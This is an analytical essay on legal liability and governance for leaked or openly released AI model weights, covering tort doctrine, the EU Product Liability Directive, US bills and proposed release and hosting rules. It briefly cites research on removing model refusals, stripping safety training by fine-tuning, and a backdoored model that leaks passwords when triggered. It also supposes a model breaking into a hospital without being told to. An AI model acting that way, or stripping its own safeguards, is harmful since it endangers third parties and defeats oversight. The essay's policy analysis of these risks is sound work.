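The Third Restatement limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful (sections 29 and 34). Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it lets someone else misbehave. In the Restatement's illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child. The hunter is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on someone's toe, because the gun's weight is not what made it careless to hand over.

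Handing over model weights without adequate safeguards is careless because someone may publish them and someone else may then misuse them. Both the engineer's upload and the stranger's crime fall within that risk. If the engineer had hidden a virus among the files and it damaged a downloader's computer, the developer would have a good defence, because the risk of a virus is not what makes handing over a plain copy of a model careless.

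Much depends on how a court describes the risk. If the developer's tests had shown that the model was good at breaking into computers, the attack on the hospital is exactly what the developer should have guarded against. The developer could more plausibly say that it had no particular reason to expect the fraud.

Earlier lawsuits against companies over deliberate attacks by others have had different outcomes. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled in favour of companies whose fertiliser products terrorists had allegedly used in the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The makers could not reasonably have foreseen how the bombers would turn ordinary products into a weapon. However, after the attacks of September 2001, a federal judge let victims' claims proceed against airlines and airport security companies, whose job included keeping hijackers off aircraft.

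*Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) also creates a difficulty for the teacher and the patient. New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers did not owe shooting victims a duty to take care in marketing and distributing guns. The guns had passed through wholesalers, shops and private owners before reaching the criminals, and the victims had not shown that different marketing would have kept the guns from the criminals. A copy of the weights can likewise pass through several people before reaching the person who uses it to cause harm.

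A developer that gave one copy to a carefully vetted insurer would probably not be held liable, either because it was not careless or because the court considered it too remote from the crime. A developer that sent a dangerous model to thousands of people it barely knew would have a much weaker argument that the criminals' acts broke the chain of causation, because it should have expected both the publication and the misuse.

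### Handing a copy to an unfit recipient

A supplier can also be liable for negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it. Section 390 of the Second Restatement requires that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use the thing in a way that risked physical harm. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother begged a gun shop not to sell a pistol to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's supreme court let the mother's claim proceed.

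The comparable case for model weights would be a developer that shared them with an insurer it knew had already let another company's model leak. Knowing that one customer in a thousand will probably be careless is not enough, because the claim concerns a particular recipient. Section 390 also uses the word "chattel", which normally means a movable physical object, and a court might not extend it to files. Even if it did, the section covers only physical harm, so it could help the patient but not the teacher.

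### The insurer's liability for its engineer

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it took every precaution. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an act falls outside the job if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer in any way. An engineer who uploads the weights because he thinks everybody should have them is acting outside his job. But an engineer who makes the repository public by mistake while sending the files to an approved contractor is still doing his job, so his employer is liable for any negligence.

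The UK Supreme Court decided a similar case about payroll records in 2020. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had received the records of nearly 100,000 employees to pass to outside auditors, but he also posted them online. The court held that Morrisons was not liable for Skelton's act because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company, even though his job had given him the opportunity.

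The insurer can still be liable for its own mistakes under Section 7.05, which makes an employer responsible for harm caused by its negligence in choosing, training or supervising staff. If managers knew that the engineer had posted confidential files before and still gave him the weights, the patient could sue the insurer for that decision, whatever the engineer's motive.

### Dividing the bill

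Suppose the teacher overcomes all these obstacles, and a jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the fraudster, 15% to the insurer, 10% to the developer and 5% to the engineer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she can collect $60,000 from the insurer, $40,000 from the developer and perhaps $20,000 from the engineer. She bears the fraudster's $280,000 share herself.

Where defendants are jointly liable, the victim can collect the full $400,000 from either the insurer or the developer, which must then try to recover the others' shares. The Restatement's volume on apportionment supports this when a defendant failed to guard against the specific risk of a deliberate wrong. Because the person who misuses a leaked model will often be impossible to find, whether liability is joint may matter more to a victim than the exact percentages. The contract between the developer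 and the insurer can shift the cost between them, but it cannot reduce what they owe the victim.

### The case for stricter liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this system lets developers off too easily. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists the need to prove negligence among the main failings of current law. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability.

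Strict liability can also apply when a criminal causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves had blown up a store of explosives to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies in charge of the explosives strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings. If courts treated a dangerous model the same way, a developer might have to pay for harm from a leak even if it had chosen its recipients well and secured every copy.

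Weil has also proposed insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Ordinary damages deter too little when the possible harm exceeds what a developer can pay. If a leak has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but a developer that can pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt would expect to pay $500 million. Punitive damages after smaller accidents could make up some of the difference.

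Others think existing law already gives developers reason to be careful, but they doubt that lawsuits can be the main safeguard. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains the law to developers whose models inflict large-scale harm or help someone else inflict it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers creating risks for other people.

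In an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. For example, a developer that calculates a 63% chance that a recipient will publish the weights has created evidence that a victim's lawyer could use. Strict liability reduces this problem because the victim doesn't have to show what the developer knew, but a developer may still avoid research that helps prove its model caused the harm.

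### What liability would do to open release

Open developers object instead that they cannot control the people who use their models or collect enough money from them to cover claims. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would punish original developers for misuse they could not predict and would hurt open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

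The objection that liability would end open release is strongest against strict liability. Suppose an open model brings the public $100 million of benefits and $10 million of harm, while its developer earns $2 million from related services. Publication is clearly worthwhile, but a strictly liable developer would lose $8 million by publishing, so it would keep the model private. Under negligence, the court can weigh the public's benefits against the harm, so the developer may owe nothing. A negligence rule would therefore not end open release, although the cost of defending lawsuits could still deter a small laboratory.

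Unlike a developer whose customer leaks the weights, one that publishes them openly makes publication certain and can't blame a disloyal engineer. But lawful users get the full benefit of its model, and it can prepare by testing what the model does without safeguards. Law-abiding companies will mostly avoid a leaked copy, so a leak brings much of the harm of open publication with fewer of the benefits.

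Courts should apply the same test to a developer who publishes weights openly and one who shares them carelessly with customers, and let facts such as how dangerous the model is decide the outcome. Publishing a modest model openly may be more reasonable than handing it carelessly to a thousand customers. Publishing a very dangerous model would be worse than a careless handover, because it would make a disaster likely rather than just possible. A blanket exemption for open releases would cover both models despite this difference.

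The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, proposes strict liability. It covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. The teacher's loss would fall far short of these thresholds. The Act would make all frontier developers that contributed to the model jointly liable, but would exempt customers, ordinary distributors, hosting companies and accredited universities.

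A developer could not shift the cost to the insurer either, because the bill voids any contract requiring a non-developer to reimburse a developer for this liability. Victims could still sue the insurer and the engineer under other laws.

The bill would make the developer of released weights liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of the release. The general rule for other models has neither limit. The bill does not define a release. If a private handover does not count as one, a developer whose customer leaks the weights could remain liable for longer than a developer that publishes the same model openly, which would give the first developer a reason to publish the weights itself. The drafters could avoid this by stating how the five-year limit applies to private copies and unauthorised uploads.

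### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to extend strict liability to software, including AI. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while rules from 1985 continue to cover earlier ones. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The teacher would have no claim, because the directive covers harm to people but not lost money, as ActuIA's article on AI agents, *Agents IA* (2026), points out. It also covers damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. The patient's injury is covered, so her case would depend mainly on whether the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

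The developer would argue that it supplied a model with working safeguards and a criminal removed them. The patient could answer that safeguards anyone can remove for a few hundred dollars do not make a downloadable model safe. The directive does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability just because a third party's act contributed to the damage, but the patient would still have to prove that the model was defective. Courts have not yet decided how the test for a defect applies to a leaked model.

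The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes its model without charge would usually qualify. The insurer's copy would not, because the developer supplied it as part of its business and the engineer had no power to put it under a free licence. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify, especially if the licence restricts their use. A manufacturer that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the product, including those that come from the model.

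Member states must turn the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's new rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A victim in Austria could not enforce the directive directly against a private company, but once the deadline has passed, the courts must interpret existing Austrian law in line with it as far as they can.

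For financial losses, European victims depend on national laws that usually require them to prove fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

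### Liability bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and does not mention compensation for victims.

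The liability rule would probably not help the teacher, because the stranger intended the fraud. It could help her only if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer. The patient might have a better claim if the stranger had told the model to attack a different target and it had broken into the hospital without being told to. Even then, the rule would have to make the developer liable for a copy it could not monitor or switch off.

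Representative Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers for harm caused by their agents, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Like the SAFE draft, it raises the question of whether an agent running on a leaked copy still counts as the developer's.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue under federal law, with separate liability provisions for developers and for deployers, who use or operate AI systems. Its definition of a developer, reproduced by congress.wiki, includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for certain purposes. That could cover both the stranger who removed the safeguards and an insurer that had fine-tuned its copy. A 2026 draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn uses the same headings for developers and deployers.

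Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in her RISE Act of 2025, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). A developer could disclose everything required and still be careless about who receives the weights, so legal protection like this should not cover sharing weights with third parties unless it also sets conditions for doing so.

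Senators were also discussing a federal "duty of care" in September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would give the government a power without giving the teacher or the patient a legal claim. But if a developer had to explain in advance why it was giving out plain copies, a victim who later obtained that explanation could much more easily show whether the developer had been careless.

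## Rules and norms proposed for sharing and open distribution

Courts deal with a leak only after somebody has been hurt. During 2026, researchers and companies proposed rules for earlier decisions: what a developer should test before sharing weights, who may have them, which documents should go with them, and what a hosting site should do when a private model appears on it. Most of these proposals were written for open releases, so they need some adjustment to fit a private copy.

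### The argument over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 a Chinese open model, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its launch set off an industry campaign to protect open weights. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others urged policymakers not to restrict open weights. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

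The signatories argue that open models let a hospital or a factory control its own data, avoid depending on one supplier and use AI without paying frontier prices. They concede that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models carry risks too, because a few companies become single points of failure and outsiders cannot see when a model goes wrong.

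The best evidence for openness is its benefit to research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July statement from Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, cites researchers' discoveries that they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The researchers needed the weights to make these discoveries. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists similar benefits but adds that having the weights does not let anyone repeat a model's training without the data and code.

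The two sides disagree most about whether open models help defence. Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the letter, and Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* reports that its founders cite a security incident at Hugging Face that month, in which an open model succeeded where closed tools failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

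Both can be right, because defenders can often repair software within days, but vaccinating a population takes longer. The signatories argue mainly from cybersecurity, so their case is stronger for publishing a model that is good at programming than for publishing one that is good at virology.

Both sides also have money at stake. Many signatories sell the chips, hosting or services that users of open models need, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Google and OpenAI signed even though most of their models are closed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

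Amodei does not want to ban open models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act if necessary, as Toh and Jain note. Two years later, the main dispute is over what developers should have to show before publishing a powerful model.

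### Testing weights as if everyone will get them

Under the first proposed rule, a developer would assess a model before sharing its weights widely as if preparing to publish them, by testing what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Thinking Machines did this before publishing its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. It ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and then fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. These versions did no better than existing open models on chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking tasks, so the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add a material risk.

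Tse and colleagues recommend testing a wider range of changes, including merging, compressing and editing the weights. They also recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model. A developer that has sold a model through an API would therefore test it again before handing over the weights, which California's law does not clearly require.

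Neither proposal says how many private recipients should trigger such an assessment. A simple count of firms would be a poor trigger, because one firm may let five people read the files and another five hundred. A better measure is the number of reader-years, or people who can read the files multiplied by the years they will have them. At the assumed 0.01% chance of publication per reader per year, 1,000 reader-years give a 9.5% chance that someone publishes the weights. All of these handovers reach that total:

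- ten firms with 100 readers each, for one year;
- 40 firms with five readers each, for five years;
- 4,000 approved researchers, for three months.

A limit of 1,000 reader-years would be easy to write into a policy and to check against contracts, but the risk it represents is uncertain. With the lowest and highest rates that Grimes estimated from exposed secrets, the chance of publication ranges from 0.4% to 22%. A developer should also set the limit lower for recipients with weak security. The limit should not be used for a model that could help cause mass deaths, because even one plain copy of such a model justifies a full assessment.

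The developer bears most of the cost, but it needs to test each model only once, not once per customer. A bad result does not have to end the deal, since the bank may just get a sealed copy. A developer with a single careful customer may still object to paying to study an event that will probably never happen. Small developers have a stronger objection, because they may be unable to hire four outside testers. Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

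If developers compare a new model only with existing open models, the danger can build up over successive releases. If each developer may publish a model 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases make the most dangerous public model 63% more dangerous, though every developer can say that it added little. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend. A leaked model complicates the comparison. Criminals can use it, so an accurate estimate of what they can already do should include it, but including it means that one recipient's carelessness makes it easier for everyone else to justify publication.

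### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Auditors could usefully check who holds copies of a company's weights, if the company asks them to.

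In a July pledge on open weights, Thinking Machines said it plans to widen access in stages, from a monitored API to hosted fine-tuning and perhaps to publishing the weights, moving on only when the evidence supports it. The pledge doesn't specify what evidence would justify each step, but the company promised a fuller framework with its tests, its criteria for access and the conditions that would make it stop.

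### Matching access to capability

To decide who may have an AI system, Toh and Jain propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They would assign a system a tier on each of four scales and apply the highest. The scales are its general capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use together with the evidence that it is safe.

Autonomy runs from level 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. Suppose a model has middling capability and a middling intended use, works in a low-risk field, but can act for long periods on a user's behalf. Its tier is

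max(2, 3, 1, 2) = 3

so it counts as a frontier system because of its autonomy alone.

The public could download the weights of learning systems and some exploration systems, but not of frontier systems. Vetted organisations would use frontier systems through a hosted service or an agreement that provides for identification, logging and revocation. An ordinary private copy of the weights does not meet those conditions, but a sealed deployment might.

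Toh and Jain prefer that independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, classify models using criteria from an international standards body, because they do not trust developers to classify their own. Others have proposed similar but less detailed schemes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing a model's openness on demonstrated safety. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that developers might one day offer some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wants regulators to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness alone.

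The scale for intended use does not work well for weights, because the same file works equally well for any purpose. Toh and Jain would put any system offered for operational use in aviation or finance in the frontier tier, however modest its abilities. If a developer offers the same weights to schools for teaching, they belong in a lower tier and anyone may download them, including an airline. Intended use is still a sensible basis for deciding who may use a hosted service.

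This rule would burden companies whose business is publishing strong models, and users who cannot rely on a foreign host. Critics can object that it concentrates the best AI in a few hands while developers elsewhere publish equivalents anyway. Toh and Jain concede both points. They expect their scheme to make the spread of frontier weights rarer and more expensive, not to end it. To soften the concentration of power, they would give vetted researchers and auditors access.

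How well that answers the critics depends on how long the delay lasts. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model three months later, the rule has given defenders three months to repair their systems. That helps a lot if the model finds flaws in software and defenders get early access to it, but much less if the danger takes years to prepare for, unless developers in other countries accept the same limit. Amodei thinks China might join a regime for testing models for biological weapons risks, because those weapons threaten China too.

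### A risk process for open releases

Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Their framework adapts an earlier one that assumed the developer would stay in control of its model. It leads a developer through six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and ends in one of three zones:

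| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable, even after malicious changes | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow: tolerable with precautions | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted or approved users |
| Red: unacceptable | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

To choose a zone, the developer weighs where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which people without that skill, including criminals, can then run. They therefore want stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones with the same abilities.

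They also prefer precautions that survive publication. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never learned, although a user can still supply it in a prompt. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. Researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. The company then offered broader access and an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

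Tse and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring after publication is the weakest part of the process. A developer cannot observe downloaded copies. It can still watch for abuse of similar hosted models, examine altered versions on public sites and share warnings with other developers, but these methods reveal types of misuse more often than individual culprits. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot recall it and can only help others defend themselves.

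A more serious problem with the yellow zone is that Tse and colleagues include controlled downloads among the options that avoid the full risk of publication. If thousands of people receive plain copies, one of them will probably publish the weights within a year. A developer should use controlled downloads only for a small group, or for a model whose weights it could tolerate becoming public. Hosted access for vetted researchers avoids this problem.

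Critics can also object that the framework has no numerical thresholds and leaves the decision to the company that wants to publish the model, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues accept that judgements will differ, and recommend outside audits with full access to the weights. That is a reasonable answer if the auditors publish their findings, because outsiders could then challenge a lenient classification before the release.

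### Documents and terms that travel with the weights

People who receive a model need to know where it came from and what they may do with it. Sungwon Chae and colleagues, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card (a page describing the model) and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than others. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample, but their cards did not mention it.

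Chae and colleagues propose three documents that work together. A safety card would describe which earlier models influenced the model, how it acquired its safety behaviour and how it performed in realistic misuse tests. A use policy would set out forbidden uses. A licence based on Apache 2.0 would attach the policy and cover both the model and its outputs.

Developers would have to write these documents, and people who pass on the model would have to keep them. Selective reporting is a risk, and legal enforcement across borders is difficult. Chae and colleagues reply that hosting sites can require users to acknowledge the terms, give well-documented models more prominence and remove models with a record of misuse. These measures should influence companies that value their reputation, but they will do little about an anonymous uploader who deletes the documents.

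A simpler notice inside a private copy's files could still be useful if it named the developer, forbade redistribution and gave an address for reporting a leak. An honest stranger who found the files would then know that they should not have been shared, which would also help the developer's trade-secret claim. Removing the notice would be evidence of the uploader's intent.

### What falls to the organisations that adopt open models

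In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open models themselves. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that such companies may have to supply safety controls that a host would otherwise provide. Cooley warns that they may also have no supplier to compensate them for harmful or inaccurate outputs.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's origin before testing its behaviour. They recommend using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. Testing alone can miss a hidden change. The security company ProjectDiscovery built a small model with a backdoor that exposed a project's passwords and keys when triggered.

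A signature proves who made a file and that nobody has altered it, but not that the holder may distribute it. If a developer signs a bank's private copy of a model and an employee uploads it, the signature will still be valid. Developers could avoid confusion by stating in the signed file who may have it.

It is fair to expect a company to secure a model it chose to run, and doing so should prevent many accidents. But a fraudster has no reason to install the recommended controls, so the guidance does not protect the fraudster's victims. It therefore supplements the duties of whoever released the weights but cannot replace them.

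### Duties for hosting sites

Once a developer no longer controls access to a model, a hosting site may be the only party that can slow its spread. Tse and colleagues suggest that identity checks and monitoring will move to hosting sites, and Chae and colleagues propose that these sites remove or restrict models linked to repeated misuse. Neither group sets out a procedure for handling an unauthorised upload.

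Hugging Face's past decisions suggest two ways to handle a dispute over uploaded weights. The platform can leave the files online while both sides explain themselves, as it did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or hide them until the uploader removes them, as it did with SDXL. Hiding the files is better when a developer shows that it has never published the weights and the uploader claims no right to them. Leaving them online is better when two parties both claim to be the developer.

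A workable duty would combine them. The site would hide the files within hours of a credible report, ask the uploader to respond, and restore the files promptly if the uploader showed a plausible right to share them. It would also block identical files, although an uploader can defeat a simple match by changing a single weight.

How quickly a site acts matters because anyone who downloads a model can post it elsewhere. Suppose people download a model 200 times an hour and each has a 0.1% chance of reposting it. If the site takes three hours to act, there is a 45% chance that another copy appears, and if it takes two days, another copy is almost certain.

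The main danger of a duty to remove reported weights is that a company could use false reports to suppress a rival's model or a lawful derivative, and a cautious site might comply every time. Short time limits, a right of reply and penalties for knowingly false reports would reduce that risk. Small sites would find the work hardest, so a legislator might apply the strictest deadlines only to large ones. The duty would not reach copies shared by torrent.

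### The rules applied to three kinds of release

The rules differ most clearly when applied to a research release like LLaMA, an early-access copy like Miqu, and an open release.

| Rule | Research release to thousands | Early-access customer | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test as if public | Required; 4,000 readers reach the suggested limit in three months | Depends on readers, time and danger | Required |
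| Match access to capability | Gated download allowed below the frontier | Plain copy allowed below the frontier | Allowed below the frontier, with conditions for stronger models |
| Risk process | Should treat the release as open, because the gate will probably fail | Not designed for this, but the tests are useful | Publish, stage or suspend, according to the zone |
| Documents and terms | Reach approved researchers, but perhaps not later holders | A notice in the files warns strangers | Published with the weights |
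| Hosting duties | Remove copies from websites, but not torrents | Remove the upload if the developer asks | Apply only if someone disputes the right to publish |

Matching access to capability would probably not have stopped LLaMA's release, because Toh and Jain allow gated downloads for models below the frontier. Testing LLaMA as if it were public would have been more useful, because Meta would have had to decide whether it could accept the model on a public network before it appeared on one a week after the February 2023 release. If Meta could accept that, an open release with proper documentation would have served honest researchers better; otherwise, Meta should have kept the files and offered hosted access.

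The rules would have made less difference in the Miqu case. Miqu was an old model derived from one that Meta had already published, so it would probably have passed a test of added risk, and Mistral never asked Hugging Face to remove it. For a more dangerous model, the same handover would have called for a full assessment, a short list of people allowed to read the weights and, if the customer only needed to run the model, a sealed copy.
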